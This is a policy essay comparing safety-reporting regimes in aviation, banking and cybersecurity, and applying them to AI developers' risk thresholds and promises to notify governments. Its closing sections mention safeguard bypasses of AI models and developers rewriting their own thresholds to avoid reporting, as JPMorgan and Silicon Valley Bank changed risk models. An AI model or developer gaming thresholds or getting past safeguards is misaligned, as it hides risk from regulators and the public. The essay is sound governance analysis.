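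Boeing's internal review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the fix could wait until 2020, when the company planned to update the software for a new version of the aircraft. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a functioning alert and had told neither the FAA nor its customers.

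Boeing and the FAA have argued that the alert was not critical to safety, and no crew procedure depended on it. But the Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence had left the Lion Air pilots less aware of their situation. The House committee thought a working alert might have led the previous crew, and then the maintenance staff, to the faulty sensor before flight 610 took off. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, wrote in 2019 that the alert had to work on every 737 MAX because it was part of the approved design, whether or not safety required it. As of September 2020, the committee knew of no penalty against Boeing over the alert.

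The case shows that a duty to report can depend heavily on who judges whether its trigger has been met. If the duty covers only defects that the manufacturer considers dangerous, Boeing's review removed the need for a report. If the trigger had been any departure from the approved design, Boeing would have had to report in August 2017, fourteen months before the Lion Air crash, regardless of how dangerous its engineers thought the defect was.

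### Later reviews and the 2020 law

The House committee blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture. It was particularly troubled by a draft FAA review from February 2019 that found Boeing had broken no rules in its work on MCAS. A regulator that checked only for compliance would have missed the problem, because an aircraft could comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

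The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, was more restrained about the agency's response to the crashes. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* describes a 2021 audit that found that key FAA staff had not properly understood MCAS, partly because Boeing had played down a change to it. In a 2023 review, the inspector general found that the FAA had followed its own process after the crashes, but HSToday reports that this process deliberately leaves a lot to engineers' judgement. The FAA had not updated its guidance on these assessments for more than a decade, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2023), and AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* lists a shortage of measurable data on human performance among the problems. The FAA's process therefore allowed the 99% assumption, which is a weakness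 in the process.

Better data is harder to collect if the manufacturer helps produce it. Before the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service, it used simulators to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information, including how a system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command could fail. They must also disclose newly discovered information that would materially change what they have submitted. This is close to a duty to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) up to date after release. Boeing's silence about its test pilot's result would be hard to reconcile with such a duty.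 Congress also ordered the National Academy of Sciences to review TARAM. According to FLYING, the review found that the method lacked appropriate public visibility.

More information does not guarantee better follow-up. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), published four years after the new law, the inspector general judged those processes ineffective.

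### NASA's reporting system

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, collects reports from individuals instead of companies. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can use it to describe anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes. They can report an event even if nobody was hurt, without having to decide whether it meets a legal definition.

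The reporter's name goes on a strip that NASA can detach from the report. Analysts with aviation experience read the account and may contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back without keeping a copy. It also removes other details that could identify the people or the airline. But NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

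If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, the pilot can produce the returned strip as proof of having reported the event. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that they reported within 10 days and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. The breach must also have been unintentional and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

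Unlike a promise of secrecy, which only removes a reason to stay silent, this arrangement gives people a reason to report. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, and suspects that a controller noticed, gains protection by reporting it to NASA quickly. Pilots therefore have a stronger motive to report events that could get them into trouble than hazards nobody would blame them for, so the number of reports on a subject is a poor guide to how common it is.

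NASA alerts the FAA and other responsible organisations to urgent hazards. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of anonymised reports, which let pilots learn about problems that pilots at other airlines have had. The surgeon who searched the FDA's database for stapler failures had no equivalent resource.

This kind of protection would not have covered Boeing's decision about the alert, because it applies to accidental breaches and Boeing chose to wait. Anonymity would have failed too, since only one company makes the 737 MAX. That limit matters for work such as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which looks to aviation reporting for lessons about AI. A confidential channel for a manufacturer's individual engineers seems more promising. In October 2017 a Boeing employee wrote to a colleague that pilots needed a bulletin about "what they may be missing". The colleague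 preferred a less formal notice, and Boeing sent neither. With a neutral body to write to, that employee might have got the information to the FAA a year before the Lion Air crash. But the FAA also did not consider the alert critical to safety, and might have done nothing.

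## Banks that exceed their own loss limits and tell only their supervisors

Large banks limit how much their traders can put at risk, measure that risk with models they build themselves, and tell supervisors when they exceed a limit. Supervisors keep most of this information confidential. Among long-established regimes, this is the closest to requiring an AI developer to report that it has exceeded its own risk threshold. Unlike the device and aviation regimes, banking also has a penalty that rises on a fixed scale when a bank's risk estimates turn out to be too low.

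### Value at risk and backtesting

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. International rules on bank capital set this share at 1 in 100. If a bank's one-day VaR is $50 million, its model implies that it will lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. VaR doesn't show how large the loss on such a day would be, and it could be $51 million or $5 billion.

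Bank managers cap the VaR that each trading desk or division may run, and a limit breach occurs when measured VaR exceeds the cap. Managers can raise the cap because they set it. Supervisors use VaR to work out how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold against its trading. A bank whose model understates VaR is therefore required to hold less capital and stays within its own limits more easily.

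Supervisors check for this by backtesting. The bank compares each day's VaR with its actual profit or loss that day and counts the days when the loss was larger, which are called exceptions. The method comes from the 1996 *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* by the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors.

The committee had to decide what counts as a day's loss. A VaR model assumes that the bank's positions don't change overnight, but actual results include trades made during the day and fees from customers, so steady fee income could hide a bad model. The committee urged banks to count exceptions both ways, once using actual results and once using the results they would have had if their positions hadn't changed. Guidance republished by SIF, the Swiss government's office for international finance, now requires both counts and uses the larger one, so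 a bank cannot choose the definition that makes its model look better.

### The traffic-light test

Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If each day is independent of the others, the probability of exactly $k$ exceptions is

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{250-k}$$

The committee used these probabilities to divide the results into three zones. The yellow zone starts at five exceptions, the lowest count for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. The red zone starts at ten, where that chance reaches 99.99%. The table shows the chance of landing in each zone for an accurate model and for two faulty ones, whose VaR covers only 98% or 95% of days instead of 99%.

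| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model | Model covering 98% | Model covering 95% | Capital multiplier (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 0.5% | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 19.0% | 3.40 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 80.5% | 4.00 |

The test catches bad models well but often misses mediocre ones. A model that covers 98% of days produces exceptions twice as often as it should, yet it falls in the green zone 44% of the time. An accurate model falls in the yellow zone by chance about one year in nine. The committee concluded that no single cut-off would keep both errors rare, so it rejected a test with only one threshold.

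In simplified form, the bank's capital requirement for trading is its average VaR (measured over ten days instead of one) times the multiplier. A bank with an average VaR of $100 million needs $300 million of capital in the green zone, $365 million after seven exceptions and $400 million after ten.

The committee chose these increases to roughly cancel what a bank gains from an optimistic model. Suppose trading results follow a normal distribution and a bank's model covers 97% of days. Its VaR is then 1.88 standard deviations when it should be 2.33, so it is about 19% too low. The model produces 7.5 exceptions a year on average. With seven, the bank's capital is $0.81 \times 3.65 \approx 2.9$ times the correct VaR. With eight, it is about 3.0 times, almost exactly what a bank with an accurate model holds in the green zone. Real trading losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution,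 and the committee set some of the increases higher to allow for this.

The committee has since revised the rules. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts it, lists multipliers of 1.50 in green, 1.70 to 1.92 in a zone now called amber, and 2.00 in red. These are much lower than the old ones because they apply to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but the penalties are the same in proportion, with five exceptions still adding 13% and ten a third. Individual trading desks must also pass backtests, updated every quarter, to keep using the bank's own model. Better Regulation's *MAR32 Internal models approach* (2020), a commercial copy of the rules, gives 1 January 2023 as the date they took effect. But Basel standards bind a bank only once its own country adopts them, and both the European Union and Britain postponed this part beyond that date.

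### What a graded penalty adds to a duty to notify

If a company's only duty is to notify its regulator, nothing happens after it reports unless an official decides to act. The official has to understand the report, persuade colleagues that it matters, and confront a company that knows its own business much better than the official does. Each step takes time, and an overworked official has good reasons to put them off.

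Under the traffic light system, by contrast, the Basle Committee told supervisors to presume that the multiplier should rise in the yellow zone unless the bank could prove that its model was sound. The bank could show, for example, that markets had become unexpectedly volatile and that nearly every model had failed at once. The committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". If the cause was a basic error, such as an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly, the increase should apply, and in severe cases the supervisor should consider banning the model. In the red zone the increase was close to automatic, with an exemption only for the most extraordinary circumstances. Under the current text supervisors "will impose" extra capital in the amber zone too, which seems to leave banks less room to argue.

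The graded scale also makes it easier for an official to act. A supervisor who could only ignore six exceptions or withdraw the bank's permission to use its model would probably ignore them. Adding 0.50 to a multiplier is a small enough step to take when the evidence is doubtful.

The approach has drawbacks. A bank with an accurate model sometimes faces a higher capital requirement because of bad luck, and a bank can avoid exceptions by overstating its VaR, although that also raises its capital requirement. Exceptions also cluster when markets shift, so ten of them may have only one cause. And the test is slow because losses take time to accumulate.

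A regulator could backtest an AI developer in a similar way. Before release, the developer would state the score it expects its model to stay under on each test of dangerous ability, even after outsiders have built better tools for it. But a bank generates 250 results a year and a developer might generate 20, so the regulator would learn very little from a ceiling that the developer expects to exceed only once in 100 tests. If the developer instead expected to exceed the ceiling once in 10 tests, two exceptions out of 20 would be normal, and five or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The larger problem is that the results may not be independent. One improved piece of agent software can raise a model's scores on many tests at once, so five exceptions may be evidence of a single change, though the regulator would still want to know about it.

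### The London Whale

The traffic light's automatic penalties apply to exceptions, not to breaches of a bank's internal limits. In 2012 JPMorgan, the largest American bank, lost about $6 billion in a part of its business that had been breaching limits for months. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained emails from the bank and its regulator.

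The losses arose in the Chief Investment Office, whose main job was to invest deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the perceived chance that companies will repay their debts. The portfolio's face value tripled to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. One trader in London, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale.

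In January the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Senior managers approved a temporary increase. At the end of the month the bank switched the office to a new VaR model, which cut its measured VaR from $132 million to $66 million although the traders had not reduced their positions. This put the office back within its limit and gave the traders room to buy more.

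JPMorgan's internal investigators later found an error in the spreadsheets behind the new model. To measure how much a rate had moved, a formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10/105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. Every movement came out half its true size, which made the portfolio look much calmer than it was. (The Basle Committee's own example of a basic error, in 1996, was a computer that divided by the wrong number.)

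VaR was one of five risk measures the bank tracked for the office. Between January and April 2012, the office exceeded its limits and warning levels on these measures more than 330 times. Another of the five, which estimated the portfolio's potential loss over a year, reached $6.3 billion in late February. A risk manager dismissed that figure as garbage, but it proved almost exactly right.

A backtest would have been slow to catch the faulty model. If trading results were normally distributed and the model's estimate was half the true VaR, losses would exceed its estimate on about 12% of days. The fifth exception would come after about two months on average and the tenth after about four, and the whole affair lasted only about four months. The bank's actual backtest would have been even slower because it covered all of the bank's trading, and this was only one portfolio. A bank can detect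 a limit breach much faster, on the same day and without losing any money.

### What the regulator knew

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan. The bank's regular risk reports to the OCC disclosed many of the breaches, and the bank had told the OCC that a new VaR model would lower the trading office's figure considerably. According to the Senate subcommittee, the examiners questioned neither the breaches nor the predicted drop, and they failed to notice when some regular reports about the trading office stopped arriving. They began asking about the trades in April, after newspapers had written about the London Whale. The subcommittee found that the OCC accepted the bank's reassurances and considered the matter closed before the end of the month.

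The OCC gave a different account. American Banker's *In Probe of Trading Losses, OCC Looking at Itself, JPM* quotes testimony by Thomas Curry, then head of the agency, that examiners had directed the bank to supply more details and were still evaluating its position when the losses grew rapidly in late April and early May. This is hard to reconcile with the subcommittee's account, which seems more reliable because it drew on the agency's internal emails. But even by Curry's account, examiners were still gathering information about the portfolio after four months of breaches.

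In oral testimony in June, the OCC (2012) said that good supervision depends on the information examiners get. The subcommittee found that JPMorgan left data about the office out of reports and played down the trades when examiners asked. The missing information does not explain the OCC's response to the 330 breaches, though, because the OCC had reports that listed many of them. MLex's *Remarks to Senate hearing on JPMorgan 'London Whale' trading loss* (2013) summarises testimony from the following March, in which Curry acknowledged that the on-site examiners had not fully grasped the risks and called for tighter scrutiny when large banks change their internal risk models.

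The breaches probably failed to alarm anyone partly because there were so many. A limit exceeded several times a day soon stops working as a warning, and examiners who saw managers treat the breaches as routine had some reason to do the same. Nobody at the OCC had to justify not acting on a breach. If the tenth breach in a month had automatically raised the bank's capital requirement, JPMorgan's managers would have had to argue their case to the OCC.

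### The bank's account

JPMorgan's first public account, on 10 May 2012, was incomplete. According to a 2013 order by the SEC, which regulates what American companies tell investors, the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion that day and stated that its disclosure controls were effective. The bank also abandoned the new VaR model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In April it had given investors the lower figure without mentioning the change of model.

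In July JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides on its internal inquiry, described the office's judgement, execution and escalation (telling senior managers about a problem) in the first quarter as "poor". The full internal report followed in January 2013 and mostly blamed the office's own staff and managers. It found that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, could have tested what they told him more carefully and bore some responsibility. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the investigators described their view of Dimon as consistent with his own conclusions. Because the inquiry was run by people who report to Dimon, it is a weak source on how much he was to blame. Its account of the spreadsheet error is easier to believe because it was against the bank's interest.

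Two days before the bank published that report, it agreed to public consent orders with the OCC and the Federal Reserve. JPMorgan said in a later filing that many of the required actions matched what its own investigators had recommended. In September 2013, more than a year after the losses, it agreed to pay $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

### The secrecy of bank supervision

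The public learned what the OCC had received only because a Senate committee could demand the documents. American law gives bank supervision unusually strong confidentiality protections. The Freedom of Information Act specifically exempts reports on a bank's examination, operation or condition that a supervisor prepares or uses. The Federal Reserve and the OCC also treat their findings as their own property, even in the bank's files, so a bank generally cannot publish its own supervisory rating. Another statute lets a bank give its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege in court, which removes a common reason to withhold them.

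Many large banks publish their VaR and the number of exceptions in their annual reports, but they do not normally publish breaches of internal limits, which were the earlier warning at JPMorgan. Supervisors' actions become public only as they become more serious. An examiner who identifies a weakness usually starts with a private finding called a "matter requiring attention", and the regulator may follow it with a private agreement. A formal order, like the ones JPMorgan accepted in 2013, is normally public.

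One argument for this secrecy is that publicity can make a bank's condition worse. Depositors who hear that supervisors are worried may withdraw their money, and a bank that could have recovered over a year can then fail within days. This argument does not apply to medical devices or aircraft, which do not become more dangerous when people read about their faults, and it mostly does not apply to AI models. Some details would help attackers, but a report that a model scored 30 on a test with a limit of 20 would not make the model more capable.

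### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion.

Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank. The review included material that the Federal Reserve normally keeps confidential. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The bank's board, managers and supervisors knew about these findings, but its depositors and investors did not.

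The bank had also breached its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. If customers leave money in low-interest accounts for years, those deposits are worth more to a bank when rates rise, and on paper that gain offsets the loss on its bonds. The change therefore reduced the measured risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. JPMorgan had got back under its VaR limit in a similar way ten years earlier, and AI developers, who can rewrite their own thresholds, could do something similar. Companies can easily avoid a duty to report limit breaches unless they must also report changes to the limit and to how they measure risk against it.

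The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and that when they did identify problems they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. They began preparing a private agreement with the bank in 2022 and also intended to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished either. Barr partly blamed a change in supervisory policy that had led staff to collect more and more evidence before acting. This in effect put the burden of proof on the supervisors, whereas the yellow zone puts it on the bank.

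Publishing the findings might not have helped. The bank's accounts already showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity, yet most depositors did not react until March 2023. If the 31 findings had been published in 2022, depositors might have ignored them too, or the run might have started a few months earlier. Publishing a finding only if the bank had not resolved it within a fixed period would carry less risk of starting a run. The bank would have time to fix the problem privately and a strong reason to do so, and officials who wanted to keep an overdue finding secret would have to record why.

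## Software flaws reported to governments before they are fixed

Someone who steals a report of an unfixed software flaw from a regulator's files can learn where to attack, even if the report is never published. Governments want these reports anyway, because a response team that knows about an attack can warn other users of the same product. The European Union began to require them in September 2026 and tries to limit the danger by asking for very little detail at first. In the United States, a related law from 2022 still needs a rule to bring it into force.

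### What manufacturers must report in the European Union

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of software and connected devices must report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They must also report severe incidents, such as an attacker taking over the channel a company uses to send out security updates. Makers don't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, however serious it is, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Ready, respond, report*.

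The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that, under European Commission guidance, a company must assess every warning sign immediately and is "aware" once it is sufficiently certain that someone is exploiting its product. The company cannot wait until it has found the root cause. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue.

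The company reports an exploited flaw in three stages. The table is based on the list of required fields in *Frequently Asked Questions* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Stage | Deadline | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Its name, the product, a title, and the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the company has done, and what users can do |
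| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | A full description, the severity and impact, details of the remedy, and anything known about the attacker |

The full description is therefore not due until users can protect themselves. Until then, a thief who broke into the files would learn only the general nature of most flaws, unless a company had volunteered more. The drawback is that the deadline for the final report never starts if no remedy appears. The authorities can ask for an interim report in the meantime. (For a severe incident the final report is due one month after the notification, whether or not the problem has a fix.)

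### Who receives the reports

Manufacturers file through a single online platform that ENISA runs. Each notification goes to the computer security incident response team of the country where the company makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time. The national team then forwards it to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available, and gives the authorities that enforce the act the information they need to do so. Filing a notification does not in itself increase a company's liability, but the reporting articles do not stop those authorities from acting on its contents.

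The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves, but it can leave out technical details that would help attackers. If it is slow to tell them, the national team may do so itself. Once a remedy exists, ENISA adds the flaw to a public database, with the manufacturer's agreement. The secrecy is meant to be temporary, whereas the FDA set no end date for keeping its stapler spreadsheets secret.

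### When a national team may delay sharing

The national team can hold a notification back from its counterparts in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this only if the risk of sharing outweighs the benefit, limits on how recipients handle the information would be inadequate, and one of several specific grounds applies.

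Suppose an Irish company sells a router in twelve EU countries. At 10:00 on Monday 1 March, the company becomes sufficiently certain that criminals are exploiting a flaw in the router. It must send an early warning by 10:00 on Tuesday and a notification by 10:00 on Thursday. On Thursday morning it tells the Irish team that a fix should be ready within 72 hours, which lets the team withhold the notification from the other eleven countries until Sunday. If the fix is late, the team must share the notification. If the company issues the fix on 20 March, its final report is due by 3 April.

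Another ground for withholding has no such time limit. If the notification contains enough information for someone to build an attack, the Irish team may withhold it until a remedy is available. One national team could therefore keep the most easily exploited flaws to itself for the longest, while defenders in eleven countries do not know that criminals are attacking a router on their networks. The regulation's partial answer is to send the other teams only the information they need to protect users.

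A team can also withhold reports from a counterpart that was recently hacked or that seems unable to keep secrets, for example because it relies on outdated software. The team can stop using the platform if the platform is compromised. The Commission evidently planned for the risk of theft.

ENISA almost always sees the full notification. It sees less if the manufacturer declares in the 72-hour notification that attackers have exploited the flaw in only one country, that sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing them would itself create an imminent high risk. ENISA then sees only that a notification exists, along with general information about the product and the exploit. If ENISA suspects a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend that the national team release the rest, but cannot order the team to do so.

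### The first months of the EU duty

Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty took effect as planned. The first version is in English only, and companies have to type each notification into a web form. ENISA postponed voluntary reports of near misses and unexploited flaws to a later phase.

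On 5 November, after a wave of cyberattacks at the start of the month, EU bodies reminded manufacturers of their reporting duty, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The reminder is little evidence of how many companies are complying, and ENISA's first report to EU governments on trends in the notifications is not due until September 2028.

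### The 2023 open letter

In October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the act, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab asked them to reconsider the duty, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also signed the letter. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) gives the full text.

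The signatories warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live database of unfixed flaws, which would tempt attackers. They thought governments might use the flaws for spying, because the draft did not forbid it and almost no EU country had transparent oversight of such use. They also feared that manufacturers would become less willing to hear from independent researchers if each discovery triggered government notifications.

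The final act, adopted in October 2024, meets some of their requests. How much of this was due to the letter is unclear.

| What the letter asked for | What the act provides |
|---|---|
| Remove the duty, or require reports only once a fix is public | The 24-hour warning stays, but the full description can wait for a remedy |
| Ban the use of reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack | The reporting articles contain no such ban |
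| Exempt flaws exploited only in good-faith research | The duty covers only exploitation by a malicious actor without the owner's permission |
| Base reporting on the international standard for disclosing flaws | National teams may delay sharing while a coordinated disclosure is under way |

The letter's signatories argued against staged reporting on the grounds that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. An early warning names a product and reveals that somebody has found a way in, which could save another attacker a lot of searching. But the duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so the warning reveals less than it would if companies had to report every flaw they found. The signatories also underrated what defenders can do before a fix is ready. An organisation that learns of an attack on its routers can restrict access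 to them or disconnect them.

The act does less about misuse by governments. National teams have to justify a delay to ENISA, but they don't have to account for what they do with a flaw while they hold it. Outsiders would find such misuse very hard to detect, so a lack of reported cases would offer little reassurance.

### The American law on cyber incidents

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires reports from the victims of attacks, such as power companies and hospitals, rather than the makers of flawed products. Victims will have to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances,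 Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.

Congress gave these reports stronger legal protection than the EU gives its notifications. The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Regulators generally may not use a report to take action against the organisation that filed it, but they may use what they learn to write new cybersecurity rules. Nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit, or demand drafts created solely to prepare it.

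If an organisation fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information and may pass it to regulators or prosecutors. An organisation that reports on time is therefore in a better legal position than one that waits for CISA to find out. NASA's reporting system gives pilots a similar incentive to report.

No one has tested these protections in practice, because the duty depends on a final rule that CISA has not yet issued. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* describes companies' earlier complaints that the proposal would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents and collect sensitive information from victims. CISA held more consultations in spring 2026, missed a September target, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October.

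*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the CIRCIA rule was still pending on 10 November. It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Until then only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations can do so voluntarily, and a separate programme can protect what they submit from disclosure.

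### The 2024 intrusion into a chemical-security tool

In January 2024, hackers broke into one of CISA's reporting tools, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Facilities that held dangerous chemicals had used it to tell the government what they stored, where they were vulnerable and how they protected themselves. The hackers got in through a commercial product, days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in that product.

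CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but it warned companies that someone might have seen their vulnerability assessments and security plans. It said the tool encrypted the data and the hackers did not have access to the keys.

The CISA breach supports the letter's claim that a government store of weaknesses can be broken into, even when a cybersecurity agency runs it. It doesn't show that such a store will leak its contents, and the hackers may not have been looking for the assessments. Encryption seems to have done more to protect the assessments than CISA's attempts to keep the hackers out, which failed.

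The tool also kept the assessments after their purpose had ended. Congress had let the legal authority for the chemical-security programme lapse in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. A rule requiring old submissions to be deleted or moved offline would have reduced the amount of data at risk.

The number of holders matters too. If a product is on sale in all 27 EU countries, at least 28 bodies will normally receive a notification about it. Suppose that each has a 1% chance per year of leaking what it holds, and that the leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then

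$$1 - 0.99^{28} \approx 25\%$$

If each body holding the technical detail had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak with two holders would be about 2%. The 1% is invented, and leaks would not be independent, because a break-in at the shared platform could expose many countries' files at once. But the calculation shows why it helps to give everyone the alert and only one or two bodies the technical detail.

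### Staged reports for AI models

An AI developer could report in stages too. If its model crossed an internal threshold for hacking ability, the first alert would need to include only the model, the threshold, whether the model was still on sale, and what the developer had done so far. Anyone who stole that alert would learn which model to try but not how to get it to help with hacking. The developer could send the test tasks, the agent software and any method of getting past the safeguards later, to fewer people.

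The EU's final deadline would not transfer well to AI models because it depends on a fix. Once a software company fixes a flaw, the old description becomes much less useful for attacking users who install the update. But an AI developer can block one way of getting past a model's safeguards without knowing whether close variants will still work. And if a model has become more capable because of better agent software, there is no flaw to fix. The detailed report would therefore need a set date.

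Unlike the maker of software that customers install, the developer of a hosted model can restrict access for everyone within hours. A regulator that received an alert could therefore ask for that restriction before it had any technical detail. This would not work for a model whose weights the developer had published.

A regulator that never saw the details could not judge whether the developer's response was adequate. Officials could read them at the developer's offices, as bank examiners do, and take away only their conclusions, so that the details could not be stolen from the regulator. This would depend on the developer showing them everything, however, and JPMorgan left data out of reports to its examiners.

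The EU's trigger also comes too late. A developer that retested its model and found that it had crossed a threshold would have no evidence that anyone had exploited the model, so a duty based on the act would not require a report. The closest match is the act's voluntary reporting of threats that could change a product's risk profile, which was not available when the platform opened.

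## AI companies' own risk thresholds and their promises to notify governments

Large AI developers write their own risk thresholds and judge for themselves when a model has crossed one. Few have promised to tell a government when that happens. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found such promises from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's policy no longer includes the promise.

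### What counts as a crossing, and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

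The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, and the second if it could stand in for the few specialists able to develop a new one. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth concerns AI that greatly speeds up research, including AI research.

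METR quoted the other companies' definitions in December 2025. Google DeepMind looked for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Meta asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that added nothing to what people could already do with other tools would probably not count. xAI relied on benchmark scores more than most companies did.

OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests are worrying, but a worrying score only means that the model may have crossed a threshold. The model's rating is a judgement based on all the evidence. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because its best tests were changing too quickly.

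The testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 illustrates how much this leaves to a company's judgment. Teams of experts wrote biology reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's second biological threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

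At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, senior leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The decision needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the same risk.

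### Promises to tell a government

Google DeepMind's promise appears in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework and remains in version 3.0. It applies if the company assesses that a model has reached one of the framework's critical levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google DeepMind then aims to "share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", but only "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI".

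Google therefore decides whether the risk is material, which authority is appropriate, what information is relevant and whether sharing it would help. The promise has no deadline. The word "unmitigated" probably matters most. If the invented developer's model rose from 5 break-in tasks to 30 and the company added filters it believed were adequate, it would have nothing to report under Google's wording, although an official might not have trusted the filters. The wording does cover a model already past a critical level whose safeguards fail after release, which a simple capability threshold misses.

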